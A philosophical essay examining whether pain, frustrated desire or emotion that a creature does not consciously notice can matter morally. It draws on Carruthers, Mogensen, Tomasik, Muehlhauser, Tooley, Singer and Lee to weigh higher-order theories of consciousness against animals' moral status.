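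The examples of morphine and the masochist separate the sensation of pain from what is bad about it. But they leave open whether the bad part is a frustrated desire or a felt unpleasantness that morphine removes and the masochist perhaps never has. Someone who thinks that only felt unpleasantness matters can accept both examples.

Carruthers next argues that a thwarted desire harms a creature only if the creature believes it has been thwarted. He imagines a woman who has left Earth forever on a rocket with no radio. Some months after she leaves, lightning destroys a statue she had commissioned of her late husband. He thinks this clearly does her no harm. So a harm must affect its victim's mind, which might seem to mean that the victim must feel it.

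To show that it need not, Carruthers describes a man called Phenumb. Phenumb sees, hears and talks like anyone else, and can feel ordinary pains, but he feels no warm glow when he succeeds and no pangs when he fails. He can still say which of his goals matter most to him. Carruthers finds it obvious that sympathy is appropriate if Phenumb has struggled towards one of these goals and learns that he has failed. The sympathy cannot be for a feeling of frustration, since Phenumb has none.

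Phenumb knows what he wants and has views about which of his desires are worth satisfying. Carruthers thinks a dog does neither, but he sees no reason why knowing about a desire should make its frustration worse. He argues that having views about one's desires doesn't matter either, using the example of a smoker who is trying to quit. She craves a cigarette but also wants not to satisfy the craving. People can sympathize with her craving even though her higher-order desire isn't frustrated. Carruthers infers that the first-order frustration itself is what deserves sympathy, both in her and in a dog.

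The two examples do not quite support this conclusion. Phenumb lacks the feelings but endorses his goals, whereas the smoker doesn't endorse her craving but presumably feels it. Sympathy might therefore require either feeling or endorsement, and a frustrated dog has neither if Carruthers is right about animals.

He does have a good explanation of why Mary's case misled him. Conscious people regard only their conscious desires as their own. They learn about any others by interpreting their own behaviour, so they can judge no better than an outsider whether frustrating those desires harms them. Mary's denial that she suffers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

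### What is awful about a bee sting

Carruthers came to think that merely frustrating a desire was an "extremely thin" sort of harm, and he looked for one that more clearly counted as suffering. In *Suffering without Subjectivity* (2004), he treats pain as a kind of perception. Feeling pain represents a quality in part of one's own body, just as seeing red represents a quality on the surface of an object. Like other perceptions, pain can be wrong. One patient's missing hand seemed to be clenched, with the nails digging into the palm. He put his good hand into a box divided by a mirror, so that its reflection appeared where the missing hand would have been. When he opened the good hand and watched the reflection, the missing hand seemed to open too, and the pain disappeared.

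Carruthers thinks that someone stung on the foot by a bee will point to her foot and say that she wants *that* to go away. She is objecting to something in her foot, not to her perception of it. If she knows how painkillers work, she may say that she doesn't care what happens in her foot as long as the feeling stops, but he regards this desire as more sophisticated and less basic. A dog can object to what is happening in its paw without representing its own perception. On this account, the first-order content makes pain awful, so a pain could be awful without being phenomenally conscious.

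This leads to a dilemma about Mary. If no desire lies behind her screams, they do not come from pain as Carruthers now understands it. If she does have a strong desire for something in her ankle to stop, but something prevents that desire from affecting what she says and plans, she is in a terrible position and people ought to sympathize with her.

On Carruthers's view, many animals could suffer from injuries, but fewer could feel disappointment or grief. He thinks these emotions hurt because the body reacts, for example with a sinking stomach or a tight chest, and the creature dislikes what it perceives in its body. An animal that fears a predator needs to dislike only the predator, not its own bodily reactions. He suggests that bodily reactions became unpleasant in themselves once animals began to rehearse actions in their minds and needed a way to judge the imagined results. He expects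 this in chimpanzees, since one that knows where food lies may dig in the wrong place to lure away a dominant rival.

The 2004 argument improves on the earlier one because it concerns what people ordinarily call suffering, but it is less independent of that argument than it looks. According to Carruthers, an animal finds its pain awful in the sense that it very much wants the pain to go away. Anyone who doubted that an unfelt, frustrated desire could harm a dog will have the same doubt about an unfelt desire for pain to stop.

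In 2005, Carruthers said that the moral landscape could arguably remain unchanged whichever theory of consciousness was correct. But he claimed only that sympathy for animals makes sense, and left whether anyone owes it to them as a question for moral theory. Many kinds of animals could receive this sympathy, because he credits even some insects with desires. Francescotti (2007), in *Animal Mind and Animal Ethics*, notes that most people will find it odd to attribute beliefs and desires to invertebrates, but finds it hard to say what the navigating honey bees and jumping spiders in Carruthers's examples lack. Carruthers later also gave up higher-order theories of consciousness, but the arguments against his first moral view don't depend on that change.

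### Can an unfelt frustration harm anyone?

A natural reply to Carruthers is that an unfelt frustration harms no one. Corporations make this reply more persuasive. Several philosophers think a company can literally have beliefs and aims, so it could want to enter a market and learn that it has failed. Yet, as Mogensen (2024) writes in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung." Carruthers could deny that Samsung has a mind, but he would then have to say what a mind needs beyond beliefs, desires and some way of acting on them.

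Mogensen thinks the problem comes from an ambiguity in the word "desire". In one sense, people want whatever they are motivated to bring about. In a narrower sense, which he takes from L. W. Sumner and Chris Heathwood, they want only what they find appealing. A guest who leaves the last slice of pizza out of politeness does what she is most motivated to do, but she makes a small sacrifice because she gives up something she wanted in the narrower sense. If only the narrower kind of desire affects how well a life goes, a company's failure to reach its targets harms nobody except the people involved in it.

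Mogensen thinks things are appealing because of an emotion or similar state with positive valence, or at least a disposition to have one. Aversion involves a negative state in the same way. The philosopher Eden Lin thinks that desires of this kind partly consist in feeling a certain way. If so, a being without consciousness could not have them, and the reply to Carruthers would succeed. Mogensen disagrees because he thinks emotions can occur unconsciously. He gives the example of a driver who is so busy controlling a skidding car that he realizes how frightened he was only when he sees how deeply his nails have dug into the steering wheel. He also cites the experiment in which hidden happy and angry faces changed how much thirsty people drank.

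The driver may have felt his fear without attending to it, and Mogensen admits that his reading of the case depends on a controversial assumption about attention. The drinking experiment raises a different problem because it is hard to believe that the hidden faces made anyone's life better or worse. Mogensen replies that the reactions were so weak that any effect on welfare would be easy to miss. Unconscious terror or rage would be a better test, but nobody has produced either in an experiment.

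Mogensen therefore turns to a story by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. On a distant planet live robots that make art, form friendships and raise families. The best science of the day shows that they have no conscious experience. A human scientist captures a small one and is about to cut it open when its mother arrives, begging him to stop and angrily insisting that he has no right to treat her child as a thing. Kagan thinks cutting it open would plainly be wrong, because the robots are agents with preferences. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong but thinks the robots' emotions explain this better, because corporations are agents too and breaking one up doesn't provoke the same horror.

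The story is weak evidence, as Mogensen partly concedes. Readers associate pleading and anger with feelings, so they may still imagine that the robots feel something after the author has told them otherwise. Carruthers warns that imagination can also mislead people in the opposite direction. When they try to imagine an unfelt pain from the inside, they fail, and they may mistake this failure for a discovery that there is nothing to care about.

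Mogensen's distinction also affects what the example of Phenumb shows. Carruthers compares Phenumb to Mr Spock, the half-Vulcan in *Star Trek*. David Chalmers imagines conscious "Vulcans" who have serious intellectual and moral goals but no pleasure, pain or other felt valence, and he thinks it would be monstrous to kill them for a trivial benefit. Mogensen answers that if they lack emotion altogether, and not just the feeling of it, satisfying their desires does not make their lives go better. They may still deserve respect because they are conscious thinkers. If people sympathize with Phenumb for a similar reason, that reason does not apply to a dog that lacks consciousness. But a frightened dog may have an emotion, even if it doesn't consciously feel it, whereas Phenumb perhaps has none.

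The objection that unfelt frustration harms nobody therefore succeeds against a desire that is only a disposition to act, but it is less decisive against one that involves emotion. Mogensen thinks the idea that unconscious emotion is enough for moral status deserves "at least modest credence", and the evidence hardly supports a stronger claim. If he is right, flies are among the animals whose moral status is worth considering. Repeated shadows passing overhead make fruit flies move and hop more, and the effect takes tens of seconds to fade. An anti-anxiety drug also makes them more willing to explore open spaces. Large language models might be excluded because many theories of emotion require a creature to register changes in its own body, though Mogensen worries that those theories fit only living things.

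### A subject who notices

Other writers think that even an emotion has no moral weight unless there is someone to notice it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, in a passage quoted by Reducing Suffering, compares a contented pig with a simple neural network correcting an error. He says that people implicitly imagine an "inner listener" who watches the pig's pleasure, but imagine none in the network. He thinks reflection creates this listener, so pigs mostly lack one.

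This assumes that a subject consists largely of self-reflection. The neural network is weak evidence for that because it lacks much more than self-reflection. It has no body to protect, and the error hasn't deprived it of anything it wants. A pig has a body and desires, and it remembers where it was hurt. Any of these differences might explain why people see a subject in the pig but not in the network. The metaphor also suggests that the pleasure is already complete before someone hears it. If the listener instead makes the state pleasant, Yudkowsky needs a theory of how reflection does that.

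Daniel Dennett sets a different requirement when he discusses the signals that protect a sleeper's joints. He thinks such signals matter only if there is an enduring, complex subject "to whom they matter because they are a source of suffering". The sleeper is enduring and complex, but the signals never make him suffer. They shift a limb and have no further effect on his life. A wound that keeps a pig from its food and makes it wary of a particular gate for months affects far more of what the pig does. Dennett may still think that pigs are not complex enough, but his example doesn't show this. It gives a reason to discount isolated bodily adjustments, whether or not the creature that makes them can think about its own mind.

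Luke Muehlhauser's example of a sprained ankle has the advantage of being an actual injury, which happened while he was playing football. He assumes that he later remembered correctly that he had felt nothing, and that an injured fish might be in the same condition. The comparison is difficult because the match was competing for his attention, while a fish on a hook has no comparable distraction and is using its whole body to get free. If the injuries people don't notice are usually ones that haven't taken over their thoughts and actions, then his failure to notice the sprain shows little about an animal whose injury has taken over everything it does.

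It also matters that the player's case lasted only five seconds. Suppose instead that he limped for a year, slept badly and snapped at his children, all because of signals from the ankle that he never noticed. Many people would hesitate to say that this was bad only for other people. Some of that hesitation comes from the lost sleep and bad temper, which he would notice. But the longer case still makes it harder to treat his not noticing the signals as settling whether they were bad for him.

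### Rewards, flames and ghosts

Like Muehlhauser, Carl Shulman expects people's first moral intuition to be to discount any process "we" are unaware of, such as those in the gut's nervous system or the brain's non-dominant hemisphere. But on reflection, he doesn't endorse the discount. In comments quoted by Reducing Suffering, he imagines that sleeping in a certain place gave him a strong reward he never noticed. He comes to want very much to sleep there, and wants to keep that desire. He would not call the desire mistaken just because the reward was unconscious.

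In his example, Shulman assumes that whatever reinforces a habit is good for the creature that acquires it. This is doubtful, because a few lines of code can strengthen a response after a reward signal, and a creature can want something more without enjoying it more. His story also ends with a conscious desire, so one could agree that it is good for Shulman to get what he now wants, while denying that the unnoticed reward was good for him on the nights when it shaped that desire. He does establish that a person can reasonably identify with the results of processes he never noticed, which counts against treating those processes as foreign to him.

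Brian Tomasik gives a matching example about pain. A man skilled at distracting himself holds a finger to a flame for 15 seconds while thinking about something else, then tells his friends that he felt no pain. The next day they ask him to do it again, and he can't bring himself to, because his brain has learned that the flame was punishing. Tomasik asks why anyone should trust the man's words over his behaviour, which implies that the flame hurt. He claims only that this could happen in a human or a similar artificial mind, not that it ever has.

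The man's later reluctance is good evidence that his brain gave the flame a strong negative value. It is evidence that the flame *hurt* only if brains cannot assign such values without feeling, which is the point in dispute. His words are not decisive either, since he might have felt the pain and forgotten it before he spoke. Tomasik notes that a higher-order theorist can say that nothing bad happened until the second day, when the man felt reluctant. This view is consistent but odd, because it implies that he was reluctant in response to something that, apart from any burn, had not been bad for him.

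In Tomasik's second case, you learn that there are invisible ghosts with brains just like yours, but made of ghostly material. They suffer when you wear a green hat and enjoy themselves when you wear a red one. Tomasik thinks you ought to change your hat even though you can't introspect their suffering, and that the same holds for processes in your own brain that the speaking, deliberating part cannot reach. In his view, people cared only about what they could introspect because they knew of nothing else, but they have since learned about these other processes through neuroscience.

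But the ghosts' brains are just like human brains, so they presumably include whatever reflection humans are capable of. A higher-order theorist can agree that the ghosts suffer, because each ghost notices its own pain. The example shows that suffering doesn't have to be accessible to the person deciding whether to care, but it leaves open whether suffering must be accessible to the one who suffers. A ghost is much more like a silent hemisphere in a split-brain patient than like an unnoticed signal in the spine.

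The example weakens one motive for the noticing-subject view. Tomasik says he believed until 2013 that only reflection on damage signals mattered, and that Shulman's comments changed his mind. He now suspects the view attracted him because any pain he could imagine was one he was already reflecting on. This would explain why people find the view obvious even if it is false. It is a reason not to rely on the intuition, but a defender of the view with an independent theory of consciousness can accept it.

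### Believing that one is in pain

Mary was assumed to have a pain without representing herself as being in pain. Conversely, someone could conceivably have a higher-order belief that she is in pain when she has no first-order pain. Philosophers call this a targetless higher-order representation. The pain in the missing hand is different because that patient did have a first-order perception, although it misrepresented his body.

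Reducing Suffering quotes Carruthers's account of an objection by Ned Block. According to the objection, it would be mysterious if a belief about a mental state had all the causal powers of that state. There is no reason to expect the belief that one is in pain to have pain's negative valence or to cause high bodily arousal, yet both seem to be crucial parts of conscious pain. Block concludes that the belief is not enough for a feeling of pain when the pain itself is absent.

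Higher-order theorists reply in different ways because they disagree about what a conscious state is. Rocco Gennaro can accept Block's conclusion because, on his view, the pain is part of the conscious state. Carruthers's theory of that period also avoids the problem, since it holds that a single perception has both first-order and higher-order content. David Rosenthal accepts that someone could have a higher-order thought about a pain that doesn't exist, and holds that it would seem to her exactly as if she were in pain. He points to dental patients who report pain although the nerve is dead or anaesthetized. The usual explanation is that they mistake fear and the vibration of the drill for pain. For Richard Brown, the higher-order state is itself the experience, so it feels the same even if its target is missing.

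The dental patients support Rosenthal's claim that people can be wrong about which state they are in. But the patients are afraid, and fear is already an unpleasant first-order state, so they are not a clean example of a thought with no target. A cleaner example would be a patient who feels no fear or vibration and has only the thought "I am in agony". Her heart isn't racing and she has no urge to push the drill away. If Rosenthal and Brown are right, her condition could still seem to her just like agony, though many people will find it more natural to say that she has a very strange false belief.

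The belief might still harm her. If she wants not to be in agony and believes that she is, she meets Carruthers's 1999 condition for a frustrated desire. But this is the same kind of harm she would suffer if she wrongly believed that her house had burned down. It comes from what the belief means to her, and in this case it depends on her caring about her own mental states. The harm in an ordinary burn doesn't seem to arise that way. The patients on morphine are some evidence for this, because they know that they are in pain and can say how intense it is, but it doesn't bother them, so the drug must remove something other than the higher-order belief.

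So pain is probably bad mostly because of its first-order valence and the desire to escape it, and a higher-order state adds little. This doesn't refute the argument for a moral boundary, because that argument requires higher-order representation to be necessary for suffering, and Block's objection shows at most that it is not sufficient. Gennaro could reply that the first-order state determines how bad a pain would be and the higher-order thought makes it felt. But then a defender of the boundary has to explain why a state that already has everything that makes pain bad is harmless until something represents it. The defender could answer that nobody feels the pain until then, but this is a good answer only if the higher-order theory is true.

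### Self-awareness and the wrong of killing

Some philosophers think self-awareness gives a being a stronger claim to life, a view that doesn't depend on any theory of pain. Michael Tooley defended a strict version in a 1972 article on abortion and infanticide, and Joshua Shepherd reconstructs it in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Self-consciousness and moral status*. Tooley held that an organism has a serious right to life only if it has "the concept of self as a continuing subject of experiences" and believes that it is such a subject.

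He argues that to have a right to something, one must be a subject of experiences who can want it, and that if one does want it, others have a duty not to take it away. A right to life is a right to go on existing as a subject of experiences, and nobody can want that without a concept of such a subject. He concludes that a creature without this concept has no right to life, although it might have a right not to suffer.

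Shepherd objects that rights do not depend so closely on desires. A stubborn four-year-old has a right to an education he doesn't want. Tooley saw part of this difficulty and eventually required only the capacity to want to go on living. But Shepherd doubts that a mere capacity creates duties. Shepherd is capable of wanting a weekend in snowy Oslo, and this obliges nobody to keep the weekend available. Tooley also allowed that people keep a right they do not currently want if they are unconscious, emotionally unbalanced or conditioned not to want it. Shepherd answers that a person can lack the wish to live without any of these conditions, and that it is hard to believe a stranger could kill her without violating her rights.

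In *Practical Ethics*, Peter Singer argues that for preference utilitarians, who judge acts by how far they satisfy preferences, killing a person is normally worse than killing another kind of being. People have plans and hopes that extend years ahead, and death thwarts nearly all of them. A fish struggling on a hook shows only that it wants the pain or fear to stop. That is a reason not to kill fish with hooks but, on this theory, not a reason against killing them instantly and without distress.

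One of Shepherd's objections is that older people may look less to the future than the young, but killing them is no less wrong. A committed preference utilitarian might accept that it is less wrong, but few others will. His better objection is that preferences about the future need not be about oneself. For example, he wants a certain child to succeed in whatever the child chooses to do, and he says a salmon has an interest in getting all the way up the stream. Neither interest involves an idea of one's own future existence.

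Singer could answer that the salmon wants only to swim against the current now, and has no preference about reaching the top. He may be right about salmon, but then the morally important capacity is the ability to represent distant events and care about them. A thought about next year is first-order, because it is about next year rather than about a mental state. A creature could have many such thoughts without ever representing its own mind. Conversely, a monkey that can tell when it has forgotten a picture represents something about its memory, yet may have no plans for next week. Singer's argument therefore draws a moral line in a different place from higher-order theories of consciousness.

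Singer's reason also conflicts with Carruthers's view of the woman on the rocket. Someone who dies instantly in her sleep never learns that her plans have failed. If a failure harms someone only when she believes it has happened, her thwarted preferences do not harm her, and she is in the same position as the fish. Carruthers can give another reason against killing her, because he allows that an event may harm someone by making her life worse than it would otherwise have been. But this reason applies to any animal with good years ahead of it, whether or not it has a concept of itself.

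Shepherd (2017), in *The Moral Insignificance of Self‐consciousness*, extends the criticism to other arguments of this type. He thinks the best-known ones value self-consciousness for what it enables a being to do, and make unwarranted assumptions about what that is. He also concludes that any value self-consciousness has in itself is too small to create strong reasons against harming or killing.

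This last claim is easier to assess with an imaginary drug that gives a pig, for a minute each day, the thought that it is the same subject as yesterday, without changing what the pig wants, enjoys or fears. It is difficult to see why killing the pig would then be much worse. A defender of Tooley might reply that the thought could not leave the pig's other attitudes unchanged, because a pig that understood that it had a future would start to hope for things and to dread losing them. That may be so, but the hopes and fears would then be reasons not to kill the pig, and other animals might have hopes and fears without the thought.

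## The charge that privileging self-reflection is dualism

Tomasik suspects that people who give moral weight only to the states a mind reflects on still rely partly on dualism, the view that experience is something beyond the physical world. Few of them would call themselves dualists, but he thinks their position makes sense only if consciousness is something extra that the brain adds to some of its processing and not to the rest.

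On Reducing Suffering, he gets there by asking what happens in the brain when someone thinks "I'm conscious". His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Some sequence of neural events produces the thought, perhaps by combining a concept of experience with a representation of oneself and with current sensory information.
2. Consciousness is nothing beyond physical processing, so no further event "lights up" the thought.
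3. Up close, these neural events probably look much like those in the rest of the brain. Self-reflection is "just one algorithm among many".
4. A higher-order theorist nevertheless says that sufficiently complex self-reflection "really is" conscious and that everything else is not.
5. Nothing in the physical description justifies such a contrast, so the theorist must be treating consciousness as an extra property that switches on.

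Tomasik supports the third step by quoting a writer who lists what all brain events have in common. Electrical waves travel along nerve fibres, chemicals cross the gaps between cells, and cells add up their inputs. The writer wonders what it could mean for some of these events to create experiences while others do not.

The last step holds only if there is no other reason to single out self-reflection. Tomasik also says that he isn't attacking any precise theory, so the charge could mean three things. The first is that a theorist believes experience is a non-physical property. The second is that she rejects that belief but still thinks there is a place or moment in the brain where processing turns into experience. Daniel Dennett calls this Cartesian materialism, because it gives up Descartes's immaterial soul but keeps the idea of a central point where everything comes together. The third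 is that she holds neither belief but prefers processes like her own conscious thinking without a good reason. Tomasik has this arbitrary preference in mind when he calls higher-order views "parochial", though it is not dualism in the usual sense.

### Belief in a non-physical property

Higher-order theorists generally try to explain consciousness in physical or functional terms. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, whose writings shaped the view Tomasik held until 2013, is one example. Damasio argues that an organism knows it is in pain only when its brain relates patterns of activity representing tissue damage to patterns representing the organism itself. But he adds that this extra step is "just as biophysical as the process that came before".

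David Rosenthal's theory also excludes an extra ingredient, because it explains a conscious perception as a combination of two states that could each occur unconsciously. If the theory is right, consciousness consists in how the two are related.

Carruthers, defending the higher-order theory that he later gave up, says that such an explanation has to show how events that don't themselves involve a property would amount to it if suitably arranged. Biochemists explained life this way by showing how chemical reactions make up metabolism and reproduction. He also warns against skipping levels. If biologists had tried to explain life directly from subatomic physics, the problem would have looked hopeless. He thinks people make the same mistake when they try to explain experience directly from the firing of neurons, and that they are more likely to find an explanation in what the brain's states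 represent and how other systems use them.

A good answer to the argument that self-reflection looks like other brain processes up close is that self-representation could be a distinctive functional kind, even if the neurons involved are quite ordinary. A process belongs to a functional kind because of what it does. Digestion, for example, breaks food down so that the body can absorb it. Stomach cells and bone cells both make proteins, use sugar and move ions across membranes, but the stomach digests food and bone does not. We can say this without believing in a non-physical digestive property.

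The comparison with digestion is limited. Once a physiologist has described how the gut breaks down food, nobody wonders whether digestion is also taking place, but people do wonder whether a creature with all the right self-representations would feel anything. David Chalmers argues that because people can imagine a physical duplicate of this world without experience, no account of functions can explain experience.

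Carruthers replies with a story about a woman who has learned to sort newly hatched chicks into two groups, A and B, by handling them. The As are male and the Bs are female, but she doesn't know this and has no idea what she is responding to. She can imagine a chick that is physically identical to one of her As but that she would recognize as a B. She would be wrong to conclude that being an A is not a physical property. Carruthers thinks people recognize their own pains in a similarly direct way, without knowing what pain consists of. They can therefore imagine someone who is physically identical to a person in pain but feels no pain, even if this is impossible.

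The chick example shows at most that a reductive explanation could succeed. Carruthers's own explanation relies on his claim that mere availability to higher-order thought gives a perception a second content, such as "seems red". To explain how a thought that never occurs could do this, he uses the example of a listener who believes a forecast of wind and cold. She is ready to infer that it will be windy, and this readiness helps to make her belief a belief in both things, even if she never draws the inference. So an unused disposition can help to determine what a state represents now. Whether a state with the extra content would feel like anything is a further question. But if Carruthers's explanation fails on that point, he has given an unsuccessful reductive explanation and has not slipped into dualism.

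### A reason to single out self-reflection

There is also a scientific reason to pay special attention to self-representation, because a theory of consciousness ought to explain why people say that they are conscious. In passages that Muehlhauser quotes, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano criticizes integrated information theory, which equates consciousness with a measure of how far a system integrates information, for failing to explain this. People cannot report many of the things in their brains, such as the state of their synapses. Integrated information could likewise be present in the brain without the brain having any information about its presence. To report an experience of green, the brain needs to represent the experience as well as the colour.

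Higher-order theorists start from this further representation, so they can single it out without appealing to a soul or showing favouritism. But the process that explains a report can differ from the state being reported. A nurse can read a patient's temperature because the thermometer has a display, but the patient had a fever before anyone looked. In an imaginary dialogue on the website Reducing Suffering, a first-order theorist compares higher-order thought to a measuring device, arguing that people never observe consciousness without higher-order thought because they need it to observe anything in their own minds. The higher-order theorist replies that consciousness *is* the observing. Neither speaker has to be a dualist, and the dialogue leaves the dispute open.

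### A finish line in the brain

Cartesian materialism is harder to avoid, because someone can reject the soul and still picture consciousness as a stage on which perceptions appear. Dennett's alternative is the multiple drafts model, which Tomasik compares to running queries on a constantly changing distributed database. A "probe", such as a question or a choice about what to do, fixes a snapshot of some of the mind's contents, and different snapshots need not agree. If a teammate had shouted "Are you hurt?" three seconds after Muehlhauser sprained his ankle, the question might have fixed an answer. Since nobody asked, a supporter of the model can deny that the pain became conscious at any exact moment.

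Rosenthal's theory doesn't require a single place in the brain where perceptions become conscious, because thoughts about different perceptions could occur in different parts of the brain. But it does seem to require a definite moment when each perception becomes conscious, which is when the thought about it occurs. Carruthers's early theory looks more like a theatre. On that theory, perceptions go to two or more short-term memory stores, and only the contents of the store available to higher-order thought are conscious. Still, he defines that store by which systems can use its contents, so it has no inner spectator and need not occupy one spot in the brain.

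These are claims about how the brain is organized, and neuroscientists might show that they are wrong. They would be confused only if the theorist couldn't say what crossing the line consists in, and Rosenthal and Carruthers each do. The accusation applies better to people who draw the line by introspection. The psychologist Susan Blackmore points out on Reducing Suffering that whenever she asks herself "Am I conscious now?", the answer is yes. She compares this to opening a fridge door to see whether the light is on. Consciousness could seem to switch on suddenly because checking for it produces it.

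Muehlhauser describes the pain from his ankle as suddenly flooding his experience. He also rejects a clear-cut Cartesian theatre and expects no sharp line between conscious and unconscious processes within one person. These positions are compatible, because the pain could have seemed to arrive all at once even if the underlying change in his brain was gradual.

### The same charge against first-order theories

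Workspace theorists also identify a point at which processing becomes conscious. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Stanislas Dehaene describes neurons in many brain areas exchanging messages until they agree on an interpretation, and says that conscious perception is complete "when they converge". Victor Lamme singles out feedback to early visual areas. Like self-reflection, broadcasting and feedback are just two of the many things brains do, and neurons carry them out in the usual way. If it is dualist to say that self-reflection alone is conscious, it should be equally dualist to say this of broadcasting or feedback.

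Muehlhauser has a related complaint about all these theories, including higher-order ones. He repeats Graziano's story about a boy at a magic show who tells his father that the trick is obvious because "the magician makes it happen that way". Muehlhauser thinks current theories leave a similar gap. A workspace theorist says that pooling information makes a state conscious but doesn't explain why this should produce an experience, or why people insist that they are having one. Muehlhauser thinks the theories may be right so far but need much more detail, and he doesn't accuse anyone of dualism.

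Tomasik accepts part of this reply. He says oversimplified versions of the favoured process are a problem for workspace theory as well as for higher-order theories. He also doesn't think a clear line separates conscious from unconscious states, as his view of implicit higher-order content suggests.

His position is consistent, but it makes the charge of dualism an objection to almost every scientific theory of consciousness, so the charge gives no reason to prefer Dehaene's theory to Rosenthal's. The comparison with digestion also defends all of these theories equally, because proponents of each can say that the process it singles out is distinctive in what it does.

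The charge of arbitrary preference applies more strongly to some of these theories than to others. Many animals could broadcast information through their brains, but Carruthers's theory requires a creature to understand the difference between "is" and "seems". He reports that children are thought to acquire this understanding between the ages of three and four, though some psychologists say two or earlier. His theory would therefore make babies' pains unconscious. People have reason to be suspicious of a criterion that closely fits the adults who proposed it, though a criterion is not arbitrary just because few creatures meet it.

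### How illusionism divides its supporters

Illusionists believe that phenomenal consciousness, as people usually conceive it, only seems to exist. Although they explicitly reject this extra property, they still disagree about whether self-reflection deserves special moral weight.

Muehlhauser explains his illusionism by comparison with the blind spot. The eye has no light receptors where the optic nerve leaves it, yet people seem to see without a gap. Scientists therefore have to explain why vision seems continuous, not how it is continuous. He thinks experiences likewise seem to have intrinsic properties that no description of the brain's workings could capture, and that this impression is mistaken. He still thinks consciousness, as he defines it by example, is real. Graziano suggests that such an impression might arise because, when someone attends to something blue, the brain computes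 a description of what it is doing and attributes an experience of blue to itself.

In another imaginary dialogue on Reducing Suffering, both speakers agree about all this. One says that only a high-level representation such as "this feels like something" contains the idea of a feeling at all, so "consciousness" is best used to refer to that representation. The other says that the representation is the brain's simplified account of a far more complicated set of processes, and that once people know this, they no longer have a reason to care only about the processes included in the account. Tomasik thinks they disagree about a definition, but that the definition matters because it affects what people care about.

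He sides with the second speaker and compares the brain's story about itself to the icons on a smartphone. If people valued smartphones morally, he thinks it would be odd to value the icons and ignore the computations behind them. But he admits the comparison is oversimplified. He assumes icons don't affect how apps run, whereas a brain's representations of its own states influence what the brain does next.

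Illusionism doesn't favour either speaker by itself. Before becoming illusionists, both might have thought that pain was bad because of its intrinsic feel. If there is no such feel, they need to say what else makes pain bad. It could be the state that represents pain as having a feel, the state being represented, or the two together. To choose between these, they need a view about what is bad for a creature, and illusionism doesn't supply one, because it is a theory of why experiences seem to have intrinsic properties.

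Muehlhauser and Tomasik reach different moral conclusions from the same starting point. In a passage quoted on Reducing Suffering, Muehlhauser says his belief that pain is bad never depended on the features illusionists deny. His hope that nothing like "whatever this is" happens to fish came from his ankle injury itself, so giving up the belief in intrinsic properties doesn't change it.

Tomasik asks what "this" refers to. Someone who believes in intrinsic feels can say it refers to the feel of pain. An illusionist might mean the brain's representation that something painful is happening, the damage signals lower in the nervous system, or both. Tomasik sees no single best answer, so he thinks illusionists must rely on other moral principles, including one against arbitrary distinctions. He concludes that the moral difference between noticed and unnoticed pain is not enormous.

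Muehlhauser can say more in reply than Tomasik allows. People can point to something without knowing its nature, as they did with water long before chemistry. The ankle example also rules out the damage signals alone as what was new when the pain arrived, because they had already been there for five seconds. But the new element could have been wider broadcasting of those signals rather than a higher-order representation, and the example leaves open whether the signals already mattered before the pain arrived.

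A defender of higher-order theory will say pain is more like the noise than the fire. That may be true, but neither illusionism nor the sequence of events in the ankle example establishes it. Muehlhauser thinks later discoveries could change his mind about the earlier processing.

The practical difference between them may also be smaller than it sounds. Tomasik gives noticed pain somewhat more weight than unnoticed pain even per neuron, and noticed pain also involves much more of the brain. If noticing a pain recruited a hundred times as many neurons, and each counted twice as much, the noticed pain would matter two hundred times as much. Tomasik could accept this and still object to giving the unnoticed pain no weight at all.

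### Aliens with different inner states

Dualists can easily explain why consciousness is uniquely important. If it is a basic part of reality, the line between beings that have it and beings that lack it is one of the most fundamental in nature. Lee (2012), in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, asks whether it can have the same importance if it is a complex physical or functional property, as reductive materialists believe. He argues that if they are right, other properties could be just as important as consciousness, but he doesn't argue for reductive materialism itself.

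Suppose that human consciousness is a kind of synchronized neural firing, about 40 times a second, that brings together information from different parts of the mind. Suppose too that some aliens have no neurons, and their minds bring information together and use it to guide action through a completely different mechanism. Because of this difference, they are not conscious. According to common sense, the aliens lack something enormously important. Lee thinks a materialist should doubt this, because the aliens have an inner state that does for them much of what consciousness does for humans.

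1. If reductive materialism is true, consciousness is a complex physical property.
2. Introspection doesn't reveal what that property consists of.
3. How significant a complex property is depends on what it consists of, and perhaps on its physical surroundings.
4. So people can judge the significance of consciousness better by studying it from outside than by having it.
5. From outside, some of the states that play a similar role in other beings look just as significant.
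6. So a reductive materialist has reason to deny that consciousness is uniquely significant.

To support the fifth step, Lee imagines a scientist who has no conscious experience but knows every physical fact about both humans and aliens. He doubts that this scientist would find anything special about the human mechanism. A natural objection is that someone who has never felt anything is badly placed to judge. Lee replies that if materialism is true, the scientist knows what consciousness is, unlike most conscious people.

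The philosopher John Hawthorne has a more precise objection to judging significance from outside. Some properties differ from truth in only a few cases, and an outside observer might find them just as significant. But someone who is told that his hair is on fire wants to know whether this is *true*, and he needs the concept of truth to explain why. Perhaps people likewise need an inside view to see why consciousness matters. Lee doesn't answer this in full, but he says it is hard to see how an inside view could reveal the importance of a property while hiding its nature. Even if Hawthorne is right, the inside view may not favour humans, since aliens that valued their own inner states would presumably regard human consciousness as a strange substitute for them.

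A functionalist such as Muehlhauser could say that the aliens are conscious after all, because what a mind is made of doesn't matter. Lee replies that this would stretch the concept of consciousness too far. If it had to cover both a human baby and an android with an adult's psychology, it might turn out to be so abstract that it also covered a bumble bee or a smartphone. To suit a functionalist, suppose instead that the aliens never represent their own mental states, but their injuries take over their attention and affect their plans for years. According to a higher-order theory, they are not conscious. Lee's argument gives even someone who accepts that theory a reason to think the aliens' injuries might still matter morally.

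The argument therefore challenges the premise that only conscious suffering matters, not the higher-order theory of consciousness. It is modeled on Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. Parfit thought a person could cease to exist and still have something just as good as survival, but he refused to say anything similar about consciousness. He found it incredible that it could be a merely verbal question whether an injured, wriggling creature was in great pain or felt nothing. Lee expects many materialists to agree with Parfit, but thinks they are mistaken because no complex material property could make so deep a difference.

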